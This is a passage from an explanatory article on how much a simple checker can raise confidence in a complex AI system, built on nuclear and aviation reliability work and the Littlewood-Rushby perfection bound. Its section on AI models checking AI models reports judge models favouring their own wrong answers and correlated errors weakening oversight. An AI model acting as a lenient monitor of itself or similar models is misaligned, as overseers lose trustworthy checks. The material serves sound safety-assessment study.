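# How much confidence a simple checker can add to a complex AI system

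## The problem: a complex system that cannot be tested enough, and a simple one that watches it

A safety checker is a simple component that watches a complex primary system and can stop or override it before it causes harm. Nuclear plants have paired the two for decades, and so have some aircraft and heart pacemakers. The primary system does the useful work, and the checker does so little that engineers can examine it far more closely. Since the 1990s, software reliability specialists have studied how small a failure probability engineers can justify claiming for such a pair, and some now study the same question for pairs whose primary system is an AI system.

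The problem arose in practice at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the station's two reactor protection systems. Either can "trip" the reactor, shutting it down into a safe state, when measurements such as temperature and pressure leave their safe range. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts to stay available. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and needs no software.

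Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the primary system's 100,000 lines of code contained no mistakes, so the requirement was a limit on how often it could fail, at first once in 10,000 occasions. According to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the experts agreed that the evidence did not support this limit but did support one failure in 1,000, and a second look at the safety case for the whole plant showed that one in 1,000 would be enough. The evidence included the largest static analysis (examining code without running it) yet attempted with the tool in question, but some of the more complex parts of the code could not be analysed this way. The testing before licensing was intensive, but the tests were not a statistical sample of what the system would meet in operation.

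Either system can trip the reactor, but the secondary one was planned to cover fewer faults. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the computer-based system would protect against all faults in the plant and the secondary one against "the less unlikely faults". Both were still being designed at the time, but under that plan the reactor would have only one automatic protection system against the rarest faults.

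### Demands, failure rates and perfection

A demand is an occasion on which a system must act correctly to avoid harm. For a protection system, it is a moment when the state of the plant requires a trip. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails on a randomly selected demand. The figure for Sizewell B's primary system was 10⁻³. Pfd suits a system that rarely has to act, while the natural measure for a system that works continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls, is a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain when each is appropriate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

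Engineers call a pair like Sizewell B's a one-out-of-two system, meaning that it is safe if either of its two channels acts correctly. In the formulas, channel A is the primary system and channel B is the checker. Littlewood and Rushby describe A by how often it fails, but for B they consider the stronger claim that it will never fail in a safety-critical way, however long it is used. They call this "perfection" rather than "correctness" because correctness means meeting a detailed list of requirements, which may itself be wrong or include things irrelevant to safety. Perfection covers only safety-critical failures caused by design. They leave out worn-out parts, as a smaller and better understood source of failure. No regulator would accept perfection as a certainty, so the claim comes with a probability of imperfection, the chance that B would fail on at least one possible demand.

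Probability applies to software failures even though a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until somebody repairs it. Nobody knows when that input will next turn up, and Littlewood points out that this uncertainty is enough to make the sequence of failures random, whatever the mechanism behind each one.

Two kinds of uncertainty are involved. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the world. A fair coin lands heads half the time, and no amount of study will improve a forecast of the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the world. We may not know whether a real coin is fair, but that doubt shrinks as we toss it more. A primary system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is like the coin's probability of heads. Someone who knew it exactly still could not say whether the system would fail on the next demand, and in practice nobody knows it exactly.

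The probability of imperfection is harder to compare to a coin toss, since a given checker either has a fault or has none. Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating the checker as a random draw from all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the problem. The probability of imperfection is then the share of those programs that contain a critical fault, and assessors can be unsure of that share just as they can be unsure of a pfd.

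### Why testing alone runs out

Testing can support modest reliability claims. If a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) were 10⁻³, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 1% at about n = 4,600. A tester who sees 4,600 representative demands and no failure can therefore state with 99% confidence that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻³. A claim of 10⁻⁴ requires 46,000 tests, and each further factor of ten requires ten times as many. This is still practical for a protection system because engineers can simulate its demands one after another, and they ran statistical tests of this kind on the Sizewell B software after licensing.

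The rule for airliners is that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. That life is between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about an hour and a half each, which is the basis for the usual requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even if a critical system meets this requirement, there is about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

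How much testing would support 10⁻⁹? Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so that its chance of running t hours without failure is e^(−λt). An observer who does not know λ has to average this over the values that he or she thinks possible. Littlewood and Strigini describe those beliefs with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours of testing without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is

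((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

For an observer who starts with no view about λ (a = 1 and b = 0), this reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a system that has run for n hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another n without failure. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of getting through the next million is only about one in a thousand.

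Showing that a system has an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours thus takes about 10⁹ hours of testing, or roughly 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing 1,000 copies in parallel would still take more than a century. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

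The starting assumption of ignorance is debatable, and an observer with good grounds for optimism will need fewer hours of testing. But those grounds have to come from somewhere other than the test. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must in effect believe before the test begins that the system meets the target.

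Finding and repairing faults during testing does not close the gap either. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 seconds after 40 failures to 1,054 seconds after 130. This less than fourfold gain took nearly twelve times as much accumulated testing. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In data from some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood's cautious advice for safety-critical software is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last repair.

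All of these numbers are also valid only if the tests are a fair sample of real use, the testers can tell a right response from a wrong one, and the future resembles the past. These conditions are difficult but possible to meet for a machine in a fixed setting.

### Why understanding the design helps, and why it fails for trained models

Airliners are still certified, and their safety record is good, because certification does not rest on testing alone. Engineers list the hazards, write requirements that remove or reduce each one, turn the requirements into a specification of how the system should work, and then show that the finished program meets the specification. At every step, someone has to explain why the required property holds. This is possible for a conventional program because people wrote each part of it for a purpose that others can inspect. The aim is justified confidence that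 the program has few or no faults, since a program that probably has no faults probably will not fail.

Such confidence also reduces the amount of testing needed. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of assessors who are 95% confident that a system has no faults. By a conservative form of Bayesian reasoning, n hours without failure then support a forecast of about 10n more. A new aircraft type might need 10⁵ failure-free hours in its first year, when few aircraft are flying, so 10⁴ hours of failure-free testing could be enough to begin service. Each year of service would then add evidence for the next.

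Experts disagree about how far to trust this method. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) claim in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check the program against its specification; the problem has always been wrong or incomplete requirements. Their example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Littlewood was more doubtful. He wrote that good practice is necessary for very reliable software but that there was no evidence that it is sufficient, and that a good record in service comes too late to justify the decision to put a system into service. In *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, 1997), a British study group likewise advised assuming design faults even in surprisingly small programs,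 and asking only for quite modest levels of demonstrated reliability. The aircraft record has grown since then and favours the method, at least for organisations as careful as aircraft makers and for programs that people can read.

Unlike such a program, a trained model gets its behaviour from numerical weights, often billions of them, that a training procedure has adjusted to fit a body of examples. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets out the consequences for assurance. The first is that a full specification seldom exists. The instruction "Find the people in this picture" does not determine the right answer for every possible picture, and if somebody could write down a rule that did, a conventional program could probably do the job. The training data therefore serve as the specification,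 and they may not match what the designers meant.

A reviewer also cannot trace the designers' intentions to the parts of the model that carry them out. In ordinary code, a reviewer can find and study the lines that, for example, keep a temperature below its limit, but there is no comparable way to study a network's weights. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge this to be some way short of the understanding that assurance needs.

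Tests also provide weaker evidence about a trained model. An engineer who tests a bridge at two loads learns something about the loads in between. Conventional software already lacks much of this continuity, and a trained model that takes images or free text as input has even less. Its output can change abruptly between two inputs that look alike, so passing tests on both is weak evidence about the inputs between them. Retraining to correct one error can change the model's behaviour on every other input, so the developer must run all the tests again. Under Littlewood's rule about repaired programs, a model that its developer updates every few months therefore never accumulates a long failure-free record.

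Adelard concludes that, for all but the simplest applications, an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software. This is a judgement about what assessors can justify. A particular model may fail very rarely, but nobody can show this in advance to the standard a reactor or airliner requires.

### What a checker might add

If nobody can show that a model behaves safely in all circumstances, it may be enough to check that it does so in the circumstances it meets. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft flown by an AI system. The aircraft counts as safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it leaves that airspace. Neither depends on how the AI system chooses its route, and engineers can assure both in the traditional way.

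Suppose assessors will accept a claim that an AI system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 10⁻³, but no lower, while the potential harm requires 10⁻⁶. The checker would have to supply the remaining factor of a thousand. Whether it can depends on what assessors can claim about the checker and how they can combine that with their claim about the AI system. If they claim that the checker is probably perfect, Littlewood and Rushby show that, under conditions they state, assessors can multiply the AI system's pfd by the probability that the checker is imperfect. In general, assessors can't multiply the pfds of two systems that both sometimes fail.

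It also depends on what sort of checking the task allows. The airspace guard and the Sizewell B trip system each monitor a primary system that is already acting on the world, so they must detect danger in time to bring it to a safe state. The trip system can shut the reactor down, but the airspace guard must be able to fly the aircraft, because an aircraft cannot simply stop in flight.

Other checkers verify an output before anyone uses it. Some automated reasoning programs supply a certificate with each answer, a record of steps that a much smaller program can confirm. The large program can be as complex as its makers like, because the checker rejects any answer with a bad certificate. Adelard notes that many of the proposed uses of AI in nuclear power are in design and maintenance, where there may be time for this kind of verification. Where waiting is harmless, rejecting an output causes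 only delay, and the checker needs neither fast sensors nor an emergency manoeuvre. But it can confirm only the property it was given to check. A certificate can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but if the premises misdescribe the plant, a checker that is working correctly can still pass a dangerous answer.

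## Why the failure rates of two fallible systems cannot be multiplied

Suppose that an AI system and its checker each have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. The pair fails only if both fail on the same demand, so it is tempting to multiply the two numbers and claim 10⁻⁶. But the chance of a double failure is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

The probability that B fails on a demand where A fails equals B's ordinary probability of failure on demand (pfd) only if the two systems' failures are independent. If A's pfd is 10⁻³ and B fails on one in ten of the demands where A fails, the pair's pfd is 10⁻⁴. If B fails on all of them, the pair is no safer than A alone.

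Littlewood and Rushby expect two software channels to fail together more often than the product of their individual failure rates implies. They base this on experiments and a mathematical model from the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the best-known experiment, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that students had written from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on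 the same million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a reference program. They estimated that the million inputs represented about twenty years of operation.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

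The number of joint failures varied widely between pairs of programs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. Multiplying their probabilities of failure on demand would predict 0.3 joint failures in the million tests. As a one-out-of-two system, the pair would have been no safer than program 8 alone. Program 24 failed on 260 inputs, but never on the same input as program 8.

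About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and most of these shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

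The experiment covered one problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Inexperience does not fully explain the shared faults, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others. Knight and Leveson also do not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than one would predict by assuming independent failures, and left open how far the result extends to other programs.

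### Some demands are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation a year earlier. In their model, demands differ in difficulty. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on demand x, when the program is a random draw from all those that a given development process might produce. The average of θ over the demands that occur in use is the expected pfd of one such program. Now let two teams work separately. On any one demand x their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The average of this over all demands is

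E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two pfds. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every demand is equally hard. So even if two teams work in complete isolation, their programs will on average fail together more often than the product implies, because a demand that makes A fail is probably a hard one, and B faces the same demand.

Suppose 1% of demands are hard, each channel fails independently on a tenth of the hard demands, and neither ever fails on an easy one. Each channel's pfd is 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. Both channels fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the product of their pfds, 10⁻⁶.

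More generally, if a fraction h of demands is hard and the channels never fail on the rest, the joint pfd is the product of the two pfds divided by h. For given pfds, multiplying them underestimates the joint pfd by a larger factor when hard demands are rarer. If only one demand in 500 were hard and each channel failed on half of those, each pfd would still be 10⁻³, but the joint pfd would be 5 × 10⁻⁴. Testing each channel on its own cannot distinguish these cases, because it measures only the two pfds.

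In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to channels that engineers build by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and

joint pfd = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the first example it is 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶, or 9.9 × 10⁻⁵. If the 1% of demands that are hard for A and the 1% that are hard for B did not overlap, the channels would never fail together, and the covariance would be −10⁻⁶.

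In principle, forced diversity can therefore make two channels fail together less often than independent channels would. Nuclear engineers aim for such diversity when they base one channel on temperature and another on pressure. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, consider it debatable whether anyone can make two methods different enough to get a negative covariance. Even if someone did, they think an assessor could hardly be certain that a particular pair had one.

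### AI models that check AI models

The same formula applies when one AI model checks another. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies it to a model that writes code and another that reviews it. Let b(x) be the chance that the first introduces a flaw in task x, and t(x) the chance that the second misses that flaw. The chance that a flaw gets through is the product of the two averages plus Cov(b, t). Ghanem argues that shared training makes this covariance larger. If both models learned what normal code looks like from similar examples, the second tends to miss the flaws that the first tends to write. Buying the checker from another company does not remove this overlap if both companies train on the same public data.

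He proposes measuring the effect by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of one indicates independence. He acknowledges that the hypothesis is untested for models that build, defend and attack the same software all failing together, but there are measurements for pairs of models.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) comes close to measuring his ratio. Six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had given each answer. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how readily each model's errors were accepted in general, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. With odds that much higher, a judge that accepts 10% of other models' wrong answers would accept between about 20% and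 49% of its own.

Using a different model as the checker avoids this effect, but different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% of the time on the smaller one. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time, respectively. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

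These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not joint failure rates. They matter most for a checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the primary system's, because it won't flag the error if both give the same wrong answer.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how alike models' mistakes are after removing the agreement expected by chance from each model's accuracy. Across 130 models, the mistakes of models from different developers grew more alike as capability rose. Nine models also judged free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine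 judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

Chen (2026) tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of standard benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder benchmark. Choosing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.46 on the mix.

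For two models with the same failure probability p and an error correlation r, the chance that both fail is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 10⁻³ and r = 0.4, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, so adding the second model cuts the pfd by a factor of 2.5 instead of a thousand. Even a weak correlation makes the multiplied figure badly wrong, as in the example where 1% of demands were hard and r is only about 0.1. But the benchmark correlations may not carry over to a safety task. Even the best of Chen's models got 8% of the questions wrong on the mix and 15% on the harder benchmark, and failures that occur once in a thousand demands could be more or less correlated than such frequent ones.

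Adding more models does not solve the problem either. When Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. That rate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, and the margin runs from about 3% to 8%. But a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%, so even good data on pairs can lead to an underestimate of how often a large group fails together.

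*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI programmers. Five coding agents running 23 models received the original missile specification and were asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screening, and 27 of those made no mistake in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The main shared fault was again geometric. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent often made no difference, as 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents in which both programs had some failures failed on exactly the same inputs.

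### How much diversity adds

A second channel usually still helps. Ron and colleagues combined their programs into every possible group of three and took a majority vote, which fails when two of the three fail. The average number of failures in a million tests dropped from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. Voting therefore reduced failures about threefold, far less than the several hundredfold that multiplying their failure rates would predict.

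Experience in service also supports diversity. Littlewood and Rushby note that by 2012 the Airbus fleet had flown for many years with apparently no critical failure in any part of its flight controls that used diverse software. They conclude that diversity works on average, but that there is very little evidence of how much it adds. An average is also a poor guide to a particular pair, as programs 8, 20 and 24 show.

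Forcing the channels to differ may reduce the errors they share. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), language models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time on one benchmark and 10% on another. With two deliberately different languages, the figures were 22% and 6%. Using different languages removed some of the shared errors but left more than half of them.

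Testing a pair of systems together can measure their dependence, but a test large enough to support the joint claim makes multiplying their failure rates unnecessary. To show with 99% confidence that a pair has a joint pfd of 10⁻⁶, testers would need about 4.6 million demands without a joint failure, and that result would establish the claim without any assumption about independence. Similarly, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the most demanding targets, experiments cannot justify assuming independence and subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

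Smaller tests can still narrow the range. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that research has found no simple upper limit on the correlation between two channels, and examines what assessors gain by recording each channel's failures as well as the system's. In one example, channels A and B have known probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) of 10⁻³ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. The assessor starts by treating every joint pfd from zero to 5 × 10⁻⁴ as equally likely, so the median is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. In 10,000 demands, A then fails ten times and B five times, but never together. The median falls to 7 × 10⁻⁵ if the assessor uses only the system's record, and to 5 × 10⁻⁵ if the assessor also uses each channel's. Even the lower median is a hundred times the product of the two pfds, which is 5 × 10⁻⁷.

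### Claims that multiply anyway

Multiplying failure rates is most attractive where direct testing is infeasible, as it is for self-driving cars. A car could have two perception systems with different sensors, such as cameras in one and radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) in the other. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to argue that if each system failed on at most one demand in 10⁴, both would fail together on at most one in 10⁸. Some scenes are hard to interpret by any method, and they do not seem to become rarer as developers collect more of them. One of their examples is a pedestrian thrown under the wheels of a driverless taxi, a case they doubt any test set would have included.

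Different sensors could still make different scenes hard for each system, as in the Littlewood–Miller model. But the car must then combine their outputs, and the software that does this can also fail. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then repeatedly changed her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other labels, so it never established where she was heading.

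Bloomfield and Rushby would keep the second perception system but rely on it for less. If it catches many of the first system's mistakes, a conventional emergency system rarely has to brake the car, so its crude interventions are tolerable. The strong safety claim then depends on the emergency system, and the argument needs only modest confidence that the two perception systems fail differently.

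Engineers involved in licensing a nuclear protection system told Littlewood and Povyakalo that they had multiplied the estimated failure probabilities of its two software-based channels. The system needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁶, and the engineers estimated the channels' pfds at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². They knew the failures might not be independent, but they expected a review of the two designs to show that any dependence was modest. They also thought both estimates were so pessimistic that the product would still be conservative.

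This defence could be right. If the true pfds were 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, their product would be 10⁻⁸, and the claim would hold even if joint failures were a hundred times as frequent as independence predicts. But the defence relies on pessimism about the channels to offset optimism about their dependence, without putting a number on either. Littlewood and Povyakalo therefore worked out what an assessor would have to believe for the pessimism to be enough.

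They start from the ratio of the joint pfd to the product of the two pfds. Independence means a ratio of exactly one, a single point on a continuous scale, so nobody can sensibly be 90% sure of it. An assessor can, however, be 90% sure that the ratio is no greater than one, a condition they call "not worse than independence". Let d be the assessor's doubt about this condition. If it holds, the joint pfd is at most pfdA × pfdB. If it does not hold, the joint pfd is still no higher than the pfd of the better channel, because the pair fails only when both channels do. Hence

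joint pfd ≤ (1 − d) × pfdA × pfdB + d × min(pfdA, pfdB)

The second term usually dominates. For two channels that each have a failure probability of 10⁻³, a 10% doubt gives a bound of about 10⁻⁴, and even a 0.1% doubt gives 2 × 10⁻⁶. Testing the pair together reduces the doubt. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the 10% doubt falls below 4% and the bound falls to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Under the formula, the nuclear claim depends heavily on the hidden margin. The product of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² is 10⁻⁶, which equals the target, so any doubt pushes the bound above it, and a doubt of 10% pushes the bound to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To meet the target, the engineers would have to justify lower pfds for the channels. With 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², a doubt of 5% is acceptable without testing the pair, and a doubt of 10% requires about 10,600 failure-free demands. With 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, the product is the same but the better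 channel is weaker, so a doubt of 10% requires about 43,700 failure-free demands. Testing on this scale is feasible for a protection system, and the plans for a proposed British reactor included 50,000 simulated demands.

The bound treats the two channel pfds as known, and it depends heavily on d. Engineers and regulators told Littlewood and Povyakalo that they would put a number on their confidence in independence, citing their detailed knowledge of the designs. It is an open question whether such numbers are more than guesses. Littlewood and Povyakalo think the method is most useful to a regulator, who can calculate the largest doubt at which a claim still holds and then judge whether the evidence justifies a smaller one.

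For two language models, the measured correlations make "not worse than independence" hard to believe. An assessor who has 90% doubt in that claim, and two models that each have a failure rate of 10⁻³, would get a bound of 9 × 10⁻⁴, barely better than one model alone. Ghanem expects more from checkers of a different kind, such as conventional analysis tools and formal proofs, which need not miss the same faults as a model within the types of fault they cover. If a checker is simple enough, assessors can also claim that it probably contains no dangerous fault.

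## The bound when the checker may be free of faults

The safety case for Sizewell B needed a combined probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁷ for the two protection systems. *The use of proof in diversity arguments* (Littlewood, 2000) describes how the assessors seem to have reached it. They could justify 10⁻³ for the software-based primary system. They claimed 10⁻⁴ for the hard-wired secondary system, a figure they regarded as very conservative because the system was so simple. Like the licensing engineers who multiplied 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻², they relied on a pessimistic figure to make up for any dependence between the two systems.

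Littlewood proposed a different claim about the secondary system: that it probably contains no design fault at all. An engineer might believe this of a simple system, on the basis of its simplicity and proof, and still never believe a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Anyone claiming such a rate accepts that the system has faults, and then needs an impracticable amount of evidence that they almost never cause failures. If the secondary system has a fault with probability 10⁻⁴, independently of the primary system's failures, the pair's pfd is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, the required 10⁻⁷.

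In 2000, Littlewood assumed this independence because he considered it more plausible than independence between two systems' failures. In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby derived it for cases where both probabilities are known.

### The proof

Let pA be the pfd of the primary system (A) and pB the probability that the checker (B) is imperfect. On a randomly selected demand, four cases are possible, since A either works or fails and B is either perfect or imperfect.

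| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | the pair is safe | the pair is safe |
| A fails | the pair is safe | the pair may fail |

The pair is safe whenever A works, because either channel is enough. It is also safe whenever B is perfect, because a perfect checker acts correctly on every demand. Three of the four cases therefore contribute nothing to the chance of failure, which leaves

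P(pair fails) = P(pair fails, given that A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect)

The first factor on the right is the chance that an imperfect checker fails on a demand where A has failed. It may be far below one, since a checker with a single obscure fault would still catch nearly everything. But it is very hard to estimate, because the demands that are hard for A may also be the ones that trigger B's fault. Littlewood and Rushby replace it with one. In other words, they assume that a checker with any fault at all fails every time A does. The equation then becomes an upper bound:

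P(pair fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

Learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on this particular demand, so the first factor in the last line is simply pA. Hence

pfd of the pair ≤ pA × pB

With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the pair's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. The proof also works in the other direction, by multiplying the chance that A fails by the chance that B is imperfect given that A has failed. When the probability that B has a fault is already known, A's failure on one demand doesn't change it, so the product is the same.

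### Why a fault in the checker is independent of a failure of the primary system

Littlewood and Rushby found that this result surprised some of their audiences and left others sceptical. It resembles the mistake of multiplying two failure rates, but here the two probabilities have different sources of randomness, as Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) explain in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. Whether A fails depends on which demand arrives, and whether B is imperfect depends on which program its developers happened to write. They finished writing B before the demand arrived, so the demand can't affect whether B has a fault. Whether A fails and whether B fails, by contrast, both depend on the same demand.

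Suppose again that 1% of demands are hard, and that A fails on a tenth of those and on no others, so that pA is 10⁻³. One in a hundred of the programs that B's developers might have written is faulty, so pB is 0.01, and a faulty one fails on every hard demand. B's pfd, averaged over all those programs, is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the two pfds would give 10⁻⁷. But a faulty B fails on every demand where A fails, so the true probability that both fail is 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher and exactly equal to the bound, pA × pB. If a faulty B failed on only a random tenth of the hard demands, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶ and the bound would be ten times too pessimistic. The bound holds in both cases, so an assessor does not need to know which applies.

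That is an advantage, because estimates of the dependence can be badly wrong. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying systems of several AI agents, shows that a certificate built on a fitted model of dependence can miss the true reliability entirely, and that more data does not correct the error.

The independence holds only when pA and pB are known numbers. Assessors who are unsure of both may revise their view of one when they learn about the other. For instance, if A fails in testing, they may wonder whether its developers misunderstood the requirements, and whether B's developers did too. This dependence is between the assessors' beliefs about pA and pB, and must be handled separately.

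### What perfection has to mean

The proof relies on three properties of perfection. First, a perfect checker cannot fail on the given demand, so the pair is safe even when A fails. Second, perfection is global: it does not vary from one demand to the next, so it is independent of A's failure. Third, the uncertainty about perfection is aleatory. The problem and the development process fix the probability pB that a checker is imperfect, so the proof can treat pB as a parameter, like a coin's probability of heads.

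The property "has a valid proof of correctness" is also global, and engineers can confirm it directly, but using it would complicate the calculation. A proof of correctness shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. If the specification sets a reactor's shutdown temperature at 350 degrees when the safe limit is 330, a checker with a flawless proof would fail on every demand that peaks between the two. The chance of a wrong specification would have to enter the calculation as another parameter, and that uncertainty is reducible by further study of the specification. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat a correctness proof as evidence for a small pB.

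A very low failure rate also gives less assurance than perfection. Suppose assessors could say only that the checker has a 99% chance of failing less than once in a million demands. The two cases with a perfect checker would no longer contribute exactly zero to the bound, which would rise by up to 10⁻⁶. This is small compared with 10⁻⁵, but a pair with such a checker could still be expected to fail eventually if it ran for long enough.

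The result also depends on how engineers connect the two channels. Littlewood and Rushby want as little coordinating machinery between the channels as possible, because a fault in it could defeat both. A textbook chapter on their method, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, adds that the system must have at least one guaranteed safe state and a perfect way to tell whether A has failed dangerously. The second condition seems too strict for a reactor's protection system, where the checker reads the state of the plant and trips the reactor whatever A is doing. A checker that inspects A's output does have to judge A, and programming mistakes in how it does so count towards pB, provided it is checking the right property.

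If the checker were certain to be perfect, pB would be zero and the pair could never fail. Littlewood noted that engineers could then stop treating the primary system as safety-critical. It would still handle nearly all demands, because it is the more capable of the two. He did not expect anyone to achieve such certainty in practice.

### Systems that operate continuously

For a primary system that works continuously, such as an AI system that steers a vehicle, let fA be the rate at which it violates a safety requirement, in failures per hour. When the checker detects a violation, it raises an alarm, and other systems then ignore the primary system's output. This turns a dangerous malfunction into a loss of function, which something else has to compensate for.

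A missed failure occurs when A violates a safety requirement and B does not detect it. B can also raise false alarms, and it might be perfect in one respect but not the other, so Littlewood and Rushby write pB1 for the probability that B is imperfect with respect to missed failures.

Consider a short interval of length δt. Only an imperfect checker can miss a failure, so

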